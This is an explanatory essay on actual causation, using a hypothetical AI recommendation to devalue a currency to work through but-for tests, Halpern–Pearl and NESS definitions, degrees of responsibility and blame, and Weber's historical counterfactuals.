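# Judging a single high-stakes decision: can an AI recommendation be credited or blamed for what followed?

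## What is being asked when one decision is credited or blamed?

Actual causation, which philosophers also call token causation, is the relation between one particular event and one particular outcome. "Smoking causes cancer" is a general rule, whereas "his smoking caused his cancer" is a claim of actual causation. Historians make such claims when they trace a war to a mobilisation order, and judges make them when they award damages. Many of these decisions happen only once, so nobody can rerun the war without the order or compare it with a set of near-identical wars.

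People now take advice from AI systems on decisions of this kind, and the recommendation gets the same credit for saving the company or blame for ruining it. The meaning of such a claim has to be clear before anyone can say what evidence would support it.

In a hypothetical case, a country in recession keeps its currency at a fixed rate to the dollar. The finance minister asks an AI system whether to devalue the currency by lowering that rate, which would make the country's exports cheaper abroad and its imports more expensive at home. The system recommends devaluing, the minister does so, and growth returns within a year. Does the AI system deserve any credit?

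### Only one course of events

The minister's supporters can point to conditions before and after the devaluation, but they need to compare the year that followed it with the same year without a devaluation. Any claim about that hypothetical year is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different.

Statisticians write the two results as Y(1), the economy with the devaluation, and Y(0), the economy without it, and call them potential outcomes. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) notes that only one of the two is observable for any one individual. The same holds for a country, and here the national accounts record only Y(1). Recessions also end without devaluations, so the return of growth doesn't show whether the economy would have recovered without this one.

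More data about the country would not close this gap, because even a complete record of cabinet meetings, trade flows and bank balances would cover only the course of events that included the devaluation. Such a record can make one claim about Y(0) much more plausible than another, but Y(0) would still be unobserved.

Medical researchers get around the problem by studying many patients. They give a drug to a random half and compare the two halves. Each patient still shows only one result, but the difference between the group averages is a fair estimate of the drug's average effect on similar patients. The minister can't make this comparison because there is only one country, one recession and one devaluation to observe.

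### "Does it help?" and "did it help?"

A drug trial answers a question about the effects of causes, namely what is likely to follow if someone takes the drug. The question about the minister concerns the causes of effects. The earlier event and the outcome are both known, and the dispute is over whether the event caused the outcome. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) traces the distinction to John Stuart Mill in 1843 and remarks that statisticians still rarely draw it. *The Probability of Causation* (2017) gives the example of Ann, who has a headache and may wonder whether aspirin would help. After she has taken it and feels better, she may wonder whether it was the aspirin that helped.

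For AI advice, the general question is whether advice of this kind helps, and the individual question is whether this advice brought about this result. A good answer to the general question does not settle the individual one, even with ideal data, as some invented numbers show.

In a hypothetical experiment, 200 countries are in much the same recession, and a random half of them devalue their currencies. Within a year, 40 of the 100 that devalue recover, compared with 20 of the 100 that do not. Devaluation therefore doubles the chance of recovery, which clearly answers the general question of whether it helps. Crediting it with the recovery of one particular country raises a different question, which is whether that country would have recovered without it.

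The comparison group implies that about 20 of the 100 devaluing countries would have recovered without devaluing, but the trial does not show which 20. If they are all among the 40 that recovered, only half of those recoveries needed the devaluation. If they are all among the 60 that stayed in recession, the devaluation harmed those 20, and all 40 recoveries needed it. The trial cannot distinguish between these cases because no country is observed both with and without a devaluation. The chance that this country's recovery needed its devaluation is therefore somewhere between 50% and 100%, and a larger trial would not narrow the range.

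*From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) makes the general point that even the best possible data on effects of causes, combined with some very strong assumptions, give only an interval for the single case. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* adds that observing other variables in the problem can tighten the interval, which is one reason to look closely at the particular case. Real evidence on devaluations is much worse than this imaginary trial would provide. Governments choose when to devalue, often when they are already in trouble, so the countries that devalue differ from the rest beforehand.

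Courts usually frame the individual question with the but-for test, under which an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) applies the test to Anders, who developed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after receiving a vaccine. If he would have fallen ill without the vaccine, it cannot be blamed for his illness. Nobody can know for certain whether he would have, so statisticians estimate a probability. *Causes of Effects via a Bayesian Model Selection Procedure* (2018) defines the probability of causation as the probability that the observed outcome would not have happened without the alleged cause. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this the probability of necessity, and it is the quantity to which the 50% to 100% range above refers.

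The but-for test is the natural place to start, but it gives the wrong answer in some cases, mainly where a backup would have produced the same outcome (preemption) or where two causes were each enough to produce it (overdetermination).

The test also needs a stated alternative to the advice. "Without the advice" might mean that the minister never consulted the system, that the system recommended keeping the fixed rate, or that a human adviser answered instead. A minister who was going to devalue anyway might have changed course if the system had advised against it. From here on, "without the advice" means that the minister never consulted the system.

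### The three links

The minister's story has three links: what led the system to its recommendation, whether the recommendation changed the decision, and whether the decision changed the outcome. Each needs different evidence. For the first, an investigator would look at the minister's question, the documents that came with it, and how the system responds when someone varies them. For the second, the investigator would look at what the minister intended beforehand, who else was pressing for devaluation, and what the cabinet discussed. For the third, the investigator would examine exports, interest rates, and how similar countries fared when they kept their exchange rates fixed.

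Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 60% chance the minister would not have devalued without the advice, and a 50% chance the recovery needed the devaluation. The 50% is the bottom of the range from the imaginary trial. If the two are independent, four possibilities follow.

| Without the advice, the minister... | Without a devaluation, growth... | Chance | Did the recovery depend on the advice? |
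| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| would not have devalued | would not have returned | 60% × 50% = 30% | Yes |
| would not have devalued | would have returned anyway | 60% × 50% = 30% | No |
| would have devalued anyway | would not have returned | 40% × 50% = 20% | No |
| would have devalued anyway | would have returned anyway | 40% × 50% = 20% | No |

The recovery depended on the advice only if the advice changed the minister's decision and the economy needed the devaluation to recover. The chance that both are true is 30%. So an observer who believes that the advice probably changed the decision, and that the devaluation was as likely as not to have been necessary, should still think that growth would probably have returned without the AI system.

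If we use 100%, the top of the range, instead of 50%, the chance that the recovery depended on the advice doubles to 60%. The same perfect trial can therefore support either "probably not" or "probably yes".

This calculation starts from the advice, so it leaves out whatever led the system to give it. Those earlier causes matter when someone wants to credit one of them. Suppose the documents that the minister gave the system included an official's memo, and there is a 50% chance that the system would not have recommended devaluation without it. If that chance is independent of the rest of the calculation, and the memo mattered only through the system's advice, the chance that the recovery depended on the memo is half of 30%, or 15%.

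The 30% depends on two assumptions. One is that whether the advice swung the minister is independent of whether the recovery needed the devaluation. There is good reason to doubt this, because in a deep slump the minister would be more likely to devalue with or without advice, and the economy would be more likely to need a devaluation. Suppose the slump is equally likely to be deep or mild. If it is deep, the chance that the advice swung the minister is 40% and the chance that the recovery needed the devaluation is 70%. If it is mild, the figures are 80% and 30%. The averages are still 60% and 50%, but the chance that the recovery depended on the advice is now the average of 28% and 24%, which is 26%, only slightly below 30%. If we knew nothing about how the two are related, the answer could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

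The other assumption is that the advice affected the economy only through the minister's decision. Suppose the recommendation leaks and exporters, expecting a cheaper currency, start hiring before the minister decides. Then the recovery might depend on the advice even if the minister was always going to devalue, and the table is wrong. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* uses similar conditions to derive limits on the probability of causation for a cause that acts through an observable intermediate step. The limits hold if the cause has no direct effect on the outcome and there is no confounding, meaning that no hidden factor influences more than one stage of the chain in the way the depth of the slump does here.

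In a real case, the investigator has to estimate figures like the 60% and the 50%, and most of the difficulty lies in defending any estimate. The arithmetic is mainly useful for showing which two figures are needed to support a claim of credit. Showing that the minister followed the advice does not establish either one.

### Four verdicts

So far "credit" has meant that the advice caused the result. In ordinary use, "credit" and "blame" also cover three other judgments: that the advice was good when the system gave it, that someone is answerable for it, and that the system deserves more or less trust from now on. Any of the four can be true without the others.

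If the system recommended devaluation because it misread a table and took the country's foreign reserves to be a tenth of their true size, the advice was bad, even if the devaluation rescued the economy. If instead the system reasoned well from accurate figures, and a drought then wiped out the harvest and deepened the recession, the drought didn't make the advice any worse. An investigator can judge the advice as it stood when given by looking at the information the system had, without an opinion on whether the true figure for causation is 30% or 60%.

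Trust concerns the next decision. A finance ministry deciding whether to consult the system again needs to know whether advice of this kind generally helps, and one recovery is little evidence of that. People can still be quick to revise their trust. University at Buffalo's *Building trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 300 working adults read workplace scenarios about relying on AI for decisions. The researchers told some participants that the AI was highly competent and described it neutrally to others, then reported no errors, minor errors or major errors. Trust fell sharply after a major error, however competent the AI had seemed. But the decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers told participants outright that the AI had erred. If the minister's economy had got worse, nobody would have known enough to tell the public that. People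 would have had to infer an error from the bad result, which is weak evidence when the economy might have got worse anyway.

Answerability concerns who must explain, pay or resign. A Wharton School survey from October 2026 found little agreement on this. Jeremy Korst, Stefano Puntoni and Prasanna Tambe led the study, *The Adaptive Advantage*, which appeared as Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). Its press release, Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026), gives a sample of 1,416 leaders and employees at large US companies. The figures on blame come from press coverage. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, which counts more than 1,000 business leaders in the survey, reports that roughly 25% of respondents held the employee who used the AI responsible for a serious mistake. About as many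 chose the employee's manager, and about as many chose the firm's risk team. Roughly 10% held the vendor responsible, and about 10% did not know. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news report, Korst told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often reply that they have never thought about it.

These managers may agree about causes. Entrepreneur also recounts a case from Leeron Walter, an executive at Teramind. An employee at a large US retailer automated customer emails with AI, and a mistake in the instructions sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. Walter, whose company sells employee-monitoring software, does not name the retailer, so the story is hard to check. If it is accurate, there is little doubt that the mistake caused the messages. Two managers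 could accept every detail and still disagree about whether the employee should answer for writing the instructions or the risk team for letting them go live. In the devaluation case, by contrast, the minister is plainly answerable for the decision, but the cause of the recovery is very uncertain.

The survey question was about AI that makes the mistake itself. Often a person decides whether to act on the AI's output, as the minister does. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that 35% of the managers in the Wharton study use AI for suggestions or drafts and leave the final decision to people, 48% let AI do the work subject to a person's approval, and 17% let it act autonomously with some monitoring. Research suggests that when a person and an AI work together, the person gets more of the blame. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* summarises one paper in which participants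 assigned more responsibility for a morally serious mistake to a human working with an AI than to a human working with another human. A second paper in the same summary found that people blame the human more for an AI's mistakes when a manual mode is merely available. By that standard, a minister who could have ignored the advice would take most of the blame for a failed devaluation, whether or not the advice had changed the decision.

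## When does the but-for test give the wrong answer?

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else would have brought about the same outcome. Suppose the finance ministry in the devaluation case also employs a human adviser who favours devaluing. The adviser sees that the AI system has already recommended it and keeps quiet, but would have recommended devaluing if the minister had not consulted the system. The minister follows the AI's recommendation, and growth returns.

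Without the system, the adviser would have given the same advice, the minister would have devalued, and growth would have returned. The but-for test therefore implies that the AI's advice did not cause the recovery. The adviser's advice can't have caused it either, because the adviser gave none. On this test, then, no advice caused the recovery, even though the minister devalued because of a recommendation. This is a case of preemption, a problem that *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) traces back to at least 1925.

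### Writing the case as equations

The philosopher David Lewis set out an influential counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. An event C depends counterfactually on an event A if C would not have happened without A. Lewis held that A causes C if C depends on A or if a chain of such dependences connects them. On this view, if C depends on B and B depends on A, then A caused C, even if C would have happened without A.

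To check claims like these, Judea Pearl and others write a case as structural equations. Each variable stands for an event, with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The case with the silent adviser needs four:

- A = 1 (the AI system recommends devaluing)
- H = not A (the human adviser recommends it only if the AI system does not)
- D = A or H (the minister devalues if either of them recommends it)
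- R = D (growth returns if the minister devalues, and not otherwise)

Working down the list gives A = 1, H = 0, D = 1 and R = 1, which is what happened.

In a structural equation, as in an assignment in a computer program, the right-hand side determines the left-hand side, and never the reverse. To find out what would have happened without the AI's advice, we replace the equation for A with A = 0 and leave the other equations unchanged. Pearl calls this an intervention. The equations then give H = 1, so D = 1 and R = 1, and the recovery still happens.

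An intervention changes only what comes later in the chain. If we instead set D to 0, so that the minister does not devalue, the AI system has still recommended devaluing and the adviser has still kept quiet, but growth does not return. The devaluation therefore passes the but-for test as a cause of the recovery, but the AI system's recommendation does not.

The advice can still count as a cause under Lewis's account of causal chains if we add a step between the recommendation and the decision. Let M stand for the recommendation reaching the minister's desk, so that M = A and D = M or H. M depends on A. D depends on M because, if the recommendation had got lost on the way, the adviser would still have kept quiet, having seen the AI system make it. R depends on D, which completes the chain from the advice to the recovery.

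But following chains of dependence also identifies causes that nobody would accept. Suppose the AI's recommendation to devalue alarms the head of the central bank, who persuades the prime minister to forbid a devaluation, so the exchange rate doesn't change. The ban depended on the recommendation, and the unchanged rate depended on the ban. By Lewis's rule, recommending a devaluation caused the currency to keep its value. Hitchcock makes the same objection with an example in which a child, Suzy, throws a stone at a window and another child, Billy, blocks it. By Lewis's rule, Suzy's throw caused the window to stay whole.

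### Holding the backup still

Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell, published a different solution with Pearl in 2001. They updated it in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. Under this modified definition, an event or set of events X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
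2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold them at the values they actually had and change X, the outcome does not happen.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The third condition keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause too.

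In the devaluation case, the AI system recommended devaluing and growth returned, so the first condition holds. To check the second, we hold H at its actual value of 0 and set A to 0. Nobody then recommends devaluing, so D = 0 and R = 0, and the second condition holds. The third holds because X is a single event. The AI's recommendation was therefore an actual cause of the recovery, even though growth would have returned without it. If we hold nothing fixed, the second condition is the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is also a cause under the modified definition.

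Suppose also that the minister receives both the AI's memo and the adviser's on the same morning, reads the AI's first, orders the devaluation at once and never opens the other. Halpern's standard example has the same structure. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. To distinguish the two memos, the model needs variables for which of them the minister acted on. The minister did not act on the adviser's memo. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the AI's memo, there is no devaluation, so the AI's memo was a cause. If we remove the adviser's memo instead, the minister still acts on the AI's, and no actual fact we could hold fixed would prevent the devaluation, so the adviser's memo was not a cause. The only difference between the memos is whether the minister read them before deciding, which an investigator can try to establish.

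### Producing a result and making a difference to it

The philosopher Ned Hall argued in 2004 that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. An outcome depends on an event if it would not have happened without the event. An event produces an outcome if a process leads from one to the other. In the case of the silent adviser, the recovery did not depend on the AI's recommendation, but the recommendation did produce it, because we can follow a process from the recommendation to the minister's order and on to the recovery.

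People who ask whether the AI system deserves credit may be asking about either relation. If the ministry is deciding whether the system was worth its price, it should consider the difference the system made, which was none, because the adviser was already on the payroll. A parliamentary committee that wants to know how the minister came to devalue should consider production, in which the adviser's unspoken opinion played no part. The 30% chance calculated earlier for the devaluation case was the chance that the recovery depended on the advice, so it concerned only the difference the advice made.

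*From Type to Token* (2026) tries to unite the two relations using Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move from place to place as events occur. The tokens' path in a single run represents production, and comparing where they can finish with and without the cause represents dependence. One diagram can represent both relations, but the two can still give different answers. In the silent adviser's case, the path would run through the AI's recommendation, but the comparison would show no difference.

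*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) gives a new definition of cause for settings in which separate actions set off continuous change. The definition is based on production, so an action counts as a cause because of what it contributes to the outcome. The paper also shows that a modified but-for test supports the definition, which suggests that production and dependence are more closely related than Hall's division implies. That result covers only linear scenarios, as the paper defines them, and the authors acknowledge that, in general, examples may be the only way to defend a definition of actual causation.

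### When both advisers recommend it

Now suppose the AI system and the human adviser each recommend devaluing without knowing about the other, and the minister reads both memos before deciding. Either memo would have been enough, so the decision is overdetermined. The equation for the adviser becomes H = 1, and D = A or H as before. Removing either recommendation alone doesn't change the decision. Holding the other at its actual value doesn't help this time, because that value is 1, which is enough to make D = 1.

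Only removing both recommendations stops the devaluation. Under the modified definition, the pair is therefore the cause, and each recommendation is part of a cause. The 2001 and 2005 versions let us, within limits, set other variables to values they did not have. If we suppose that the adviser kept quiet, the devaluation depends on the AI system's recommendation. By the same reasoning, it depends on the adviser's recommendation if we suppose that the AI system made none, so each recommendation is a cause by itself.

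Halpern compares the definitions using a forest fire that follows both a lightning strike and an arsonist's dropped match. If the wood was so wet that the fire needed both, each passes the but-for test and is a full cause under every version. If either was enough, each is still a full cause under the earlier versions but only part of a cause under the modified one. Halpern counts this distinction in favour of the modified definition.

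The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the law's own answer, the NESS test. It counts a condition as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of conditions that actually held and were together enough for the outcome. The AI's recommendation was enough by itself for the devaluation, so it forms a sufficient set of one. Without the recommendation, that set is no longer sufficient, so the recommendation was a cause. The same reasoning makes the adviser's recommendation a cause. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains that Wright calls this weak necessity, to distinguish it from the strong necessity that the but-for test demands. Under weak necessity, the recommendation only has to be necessary for one particular set to be sufficient, even if the outcome would have happened without it.

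The NESS test depends on what "sufficient" means, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, complains that definitions in ordinary English leave such terms open to interpretation. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) presents a formal version of NESS that agrees with Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of causation under certain conditions. Those conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered.

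None of these tests measures how much each cause mattered. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any single vote for the winner decides the result, so each of the 11 voters has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six could have reversed the result without other votes changing, so N is 0 and each of the six has a degree of 1.

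The AI system and the adviser each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the devaluation. With five independent advisers, any one of whom would have been enough, each would have 1/5. A court could not use these degrees to divide damages, because they need not add up to 1. The degrees of the six winning voters in the 6–5 election, for example, add up to 6. However, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

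Chockler and Halpern define "blame" narrowly, as the degree of responsibility someone should expect to have, given what they know. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the rest have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

If the human adviser sends a memo while thinking it equally likely that the AI system has or has not made the same recommendation, the adviser's degree of blame for a bad devaluation is 3/4. This is the average of the adviser's degree of responsibility in the two cases, which is 1/2 if the AI system has made the recommendation and 1 if it has not. Halpern adds that in legal arguments, what people should have known may matter more than what they did know.

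### Switches and omissions

Some advice affects only how an outcome comes about. Suppose the minister has already decided to devalue and asks the AI system whether to do it in one step or over several months. The system recommends one step, and growth returns, as it would have on either plan. Most people would not credit that advice with the recovery.

Philosophers discuss such cases with the example of a railway switch. An engineer flips the switch to send a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin further on and the train arrives either way. Halpern shows that whether the flip counts as a cause of the arrival depends on which variables the model includes. If one variable records which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause under any version of the Halpern–Pearl definition. If we add variables for whether each track is blocked, the flip is a cause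 under the 2001 and 2005 versions, because they let us suppose that the left track is blocked. The modified version doesn't allow this, since neither track was actually blocked, so under that version the flip is not a cause. But if the model has one variable for "the train went left" and another for "the train went right", the flip is a cause even under the modified version. We can hold fixed the fact that the train did not go left, and then without the flip it takes neither track and doesn't arrive.

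The minister's choice of plan can be written in that last way. Let S stand for the advice to devalue in one step, O for a one-step devaluation and G for a gradual one. Then O = S, G = not S, and R = O or G. With the extra step M included, the silent adviser's case has the same equations under different variable names: M = A, H = not A, and D = M or H. Under any definition that uses only the equations, either both pieces of advice are causes or neither is. Yet most people would call the advice a cause when it displaced a silent adviser, but not when it picked a plan.

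The same thing happens when someone guards against a threat that never occurs. In an example of Hitchcock's that Halpern uses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, the assassin decides not to poison it, and the man survives. He survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, and both are true. This case has the same logical structure as two advisers making the same recommendation, yet few people would say the antidote saved him.

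| Did this event cause the outcome? | But-for test | Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Modified definition, 2015 | NESS test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's advice, with a silent adviser as backup | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The AI's advice, when the adviser also recommends devaluing | No | Yes | Part of a cause | Yes |
| Flipping the switch, with variables for blocked tracks | No | Yes | No | Yes |
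| Flipping the switch, with a variable for each track taken | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The antidote, with no poison | No | Yes | Part of a cause | Yes |

The but-for test counts none of the candidates in the table as causes, while the NESS test counts all of them. The modified definition is more selective, but it still gives the same result for the antidote as for the AI's advice in the second row.

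Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, conclude that a definition of causation has to draw on more than the equations. They add information about what is normal and consider only alternatives at least as normal as what actually happened. For example, someone leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home ten minutes late because of unusually heavy traffic. Leaving at 5:20 would also have prevented the delay, but people blame the traffic. Under this rule, the engineer does not count as a cause, because it is less normal for a train switched to the left track to go nowhere than to arrive. The bodyguard does not count as a cause either, because crediting the antidote requires imagining a poisoning, and a world with a poisoning is not at least as normal as one without.

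Such a rule matters even more for omissions. Suppose the minister devalues, the country runs out of foreign reserves and the economy collapses. The AI system never mentioned that reserves were low, and neither did the central bank, the ministry's economists or any newspaper. A warning from any of them would have stopped the minister, so by the but-for test each silence caused the collapse. A rule about normality can single out the silence that broke an expectation. The system's silence did so if the ministry had set it up to check reserves before recommending anything, but not if the minister had only asked it to draft a speech.

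However, the same rule can reverse the verdict in the silent adviser's case. To show that the AI's advice was a cause, we had to imagine that both the system and the adviser were silent. If it is the adviser's job to speak whenever the system does not, that situation is less normal than what actually happened, so the rule excludes it and the AI's advice no longer counts as a cause. It would be strange if the system's role in the devaluation depended on how conscientious the adviser usually was.

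Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, raises a similar objection to the work of the philosophers Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who have proposed seven definitions of actual causation. Some of their earlier definitions distinguish switches from preemption by the structure of the equations, while their three most recent ones use deviancy, meaning whether something is out of the ordinary. Beckers argues that these three give the wrong answer about preemption whenever the backup is not deviant. A ministry adviser doing a routine job seems to be such a backup.

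### When the outcome is partly a matter of chance

The equations so far are deterministic, but ministers and economies are less predictable. Suppose the minister has an 80% chance of devaluing if the AI system recommends it, a 95% chance if the human adviser does, and a 0% chance if neither does. The adviser again speaks only if the AI system does not. The system's recommendation therefore lowered the chance of a devaluation from 95% to 80%. Yet if the minister devalued, the recommendation clearly led to it. If we hold the adviser's silence fixed, the recommendation raised the chance from 0% to 80%.

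*A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition* (Fenton-Glynn, 2016) adapts the Halpern–Pearl approach to cases of this kind. But an action can raise the chance of a result without causing it, as the imaginary trial of 200 countries showed.

Halpern prefers to keep the equations free of chance. The modeller puts everything unknown into background variables, such as the minister's mood or the state of the harvest, and assigns probabilities to those. We can then work out the probability that the advice was a cause. The 60% and 50% used earlier for the minister and the economy fit this approach.

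In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) uses equations that allow the same causes to have more than one possible effect. He defines an event as an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in some simplified version of the model. He bases this definition on his view that the purpose of causal statements is to help people communicate and learn a causal model. Because he doesn't start from standard examples such as Suzy and Billy, a critic would need more than an example with a surprising verdict.

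### New definitions and an algorithm

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) defines causation without structural equations. Under its definition, A caused B if both happened, A contains nothing superfluous, and there is some true statement C such that if A had been false and C still true, B would have been false. In the silent adviser's case, C is "the adviser kept quiet". When the statements are restricted to simple facts about variables, this definition gives the same results as the 2015 one, so it does not change the answers about preemption or overdetermination.

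The definition does cover more kinds of claim. It allows beliefs to be causes, so we can ask whether the minister's belief that the system was reliable led to the devaluation. It can also handle backtracking, in which we let earlier facts differ too. An intervention removes the AI's advice and leaves everything before it unchanged. But a minister who never consulted an AI system might have distrusted computers and relied on human advisers, and a backtracking counterfactual can take that into account. However, without the equations to settle which counterfactuals are true, someone first has to say which ones are.

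Finding every cause can take a lot of computation, even when the equations are known. In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) present TrAC. They describe it as the first algorithm proven to list all the actual causes of an event under the modified definition, and nothing else. TrAC works backwards from the alternative outcome. For each set of variables that someone might change or hold fixed, it finds the combinations of values that would have prevented what happened. For Suzy and Billy, it returns Suzy's throw and the impact of her rock on the bottle.

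The researchers tested TrAC on randomly generated models with yes-or-no variables and found it practical for up to 15 of them. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the model. Fifteen variables would be plenty to model the silent adviser but too few for a cabinet crisis. TrAC also requires the model's equations to be known in advance, and nobody in a finance ministry has them.

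Researchers have proposed definitions of actual causation for five decades and still don't agree on one. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. Hitchcock suggests that actual causation, like justice, may have several sides and no precise definition, while the dependences that the equations describe remain objective.

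The number of definitions exaggerates the disagreement. Beckers proves that the latest definition by Andreas and Günther, which they present as a rival to counterfactual theories, is equivalent to one of their earlier definitions and also to a counterfactual one, so all three agree on every possible case. Production and dependence, by contrast, give opposite answers about the silent adviser, and the ministry and the parliamentary committee each had a good reason to want a different one. That is a reason to accept at least these two senses of "cause" and to ask anyone who credits the AI system which one they mean.

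### The verdict depends on the model

The main objection to all of this is that people can get the verdict they want by choosing the right variables. In the case of the two advisers who both recommended devaluing, someone who wants to credit the AI system could add a variable B, for "only the human adviser recommended devaluing". Then B = H and not A, and D = A or B. These equations predict the same decision as before for every combination of advice. But B was actually 0, so the modified definition lets us hold it there, and removing the AI's recommendation then stops the devaluation. The AI's recommendation is now a cause by itself, and the human adviser's is not even part of one. Someone who wants to credit the human adviser can reverse the result with a variable for "only the AI recommended devaluing".

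Halpern does the same with the lightning and the match. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) shows the problem in an engineering model of a doorbell. Adding a variable that only combines two others removes a cause, even though the models with and without that variable are logically equivalent.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but once someone has made it, the world determines which equations correctly describe what would happen if we changed those variables. They also think some subjectivity is reasonable. After a serious traffic accident, an engineer may blame the road's design, a sociologist the pub nearby and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up, and all of them can be right. But the choice needs a justification. A lawyer who blames faulty brakes has to defend the model behind the claim, and the other side can attack it. Halpern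 regards this dependence on a model as an advantage, because it moves the argument to which model better represents the world.

This reply works well when the disputed variable represents a fact that evidence could reveal. For example, evidence could reveal which memo the minister acted on, because the minister opened only one. But anyone who knows what the two advisers recommended already knows the value of B, so an investigation could add nothing to it. An investigator can reasonably refuse to let such a variable decide who gets the credit.

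The reply is weaker for switches. Whether the train went left is an observable fact, and a model that includes it still gives a verdict that most people reject. Taking into account what is normal can correct the verdict, but Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that this makes the model harder to justify, because "normal" can mean statistically common, socially conventional or morally required.

Even if everyone agreed on the variables, a definition of causation would give a verdict only once the equations were known, and those have to come from elsewhere. In the silent adviser's case, H = not A was given. In a real ministry, it would be a claim about what the adviser would have done, and R = D would be a claim about the whole economy. Suppose a boom in exports would have restored growth without a devaluation. Then, with the adviser's silence held fixed, removing the AI's advice still prevents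 the devaluation, but growth returns anyway. In that case, the advice and the boom are at most a joint cause of the recovery.

The earlier figures, 60% for the minister and 50% for the economy, gave a 30% chance that the recovery depended on the advice. In the other 40% of cases, the minister would have devalued anyway. If that is always because a silent adviser would have stepped in, the AI's advice still counts as a cause of the devaluation under the modified definition, and the chance that it caused the recovery rises to 50%. If it is always because the minister had already decided to devalue, the advice was at most part of a cause, and the chance stays at 30%. Anyone using the modified definition therefore has to find out both whether the minister would have devalued anyway and why.

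## How do historians judge what would have happened, and how reliable are they?

Historians often have to decide whether a leader would have done something anyway. They can't rerun the past, so they argue from the facts of the situation and what they know about how people usually behave. The German sociologist Max Weber explained how these arguments work in a 1906 essay, translated in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*.

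### Weber on the battle of Marathon

In 490 BC, an Athenian army defeated a Persian invasion force at Marathon. The historian Eduard Meyer thought this battle did much to decide the future of Western culture, a claim that Book and Sword's *Max Weber vs. Eduard Meyer on Marathon* (2021) traces to Meyer's history of the ancient world. Meyer argued that if Persia had won, it would have ruled Greece through Greek priests and oracles, much as it ruled the Jews through their own religion. Greece would then have developed a religious culture instead of the free and worldly one that produced its drama and historical writing.

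Weber pointed out that Meyer's claim depends on events that never took place. The reasoning behind it has four steps:

1. Decide which feature of the outcome needs explaining. Meyer wanted to explain why Greek culture stayed free of priestly control, and most other details of Greek history were irrelevant to that.
2. Remove or change one factor, in this case the Athenian victory.
3. Establish the relevant facts about the situation, such as the existence of Greek oracles and Persia's use of local religions.
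4. Apply general knowledge about how people behave, and ask what those facts would then have led to.

A factor was causally insignificant if, without it, the outcome would have been the same in the respects that matter. Weber's procedure is therefore a version of the but-for test that also specifies where the answer comes from.

The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. Persia had ruled the Greek cities of Ionia, on the coast of modern Turkey, for most of the half-century before Marathon, and the philosopher Heraclitus lived in one of them. A critic could cite Ionia as evidence that Persian rule did not stifle free thought. The two historians can't settle that argument with Weber's method, but they can use it to identify what they disagree about.

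Weber also distinguished adequate causes from chance causes, an idea he took from the physiologist Johannes von Kries. An adequate cause is a set of conditions that would produce the outcome in most of the circumstances we can imagine alongside them. In a loaded die, for example, the displaced weight favours a six however the player throws. The way the player shakes the box also helps determine each result, but no general rule connects a particular shake with a six.

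Weber applied the distinction to Berlin in March 1848, when two shots near the royal palace set off street fighting. Meyer thought any accident would have started the conflict. If so, political and social conditions were the adequate cause of the revolution, and the shots hardly mattered. But if Berlin would probably have stayed peaceful without them, Weber would say the shots caused the revolution by chance. Bismarck's decision to go to war with Austria in 1866 differed from the shots as Meyer saw them, because the other conditions at the time could easily have led to a different outcome, such as Austria giving up Venice peacefully.

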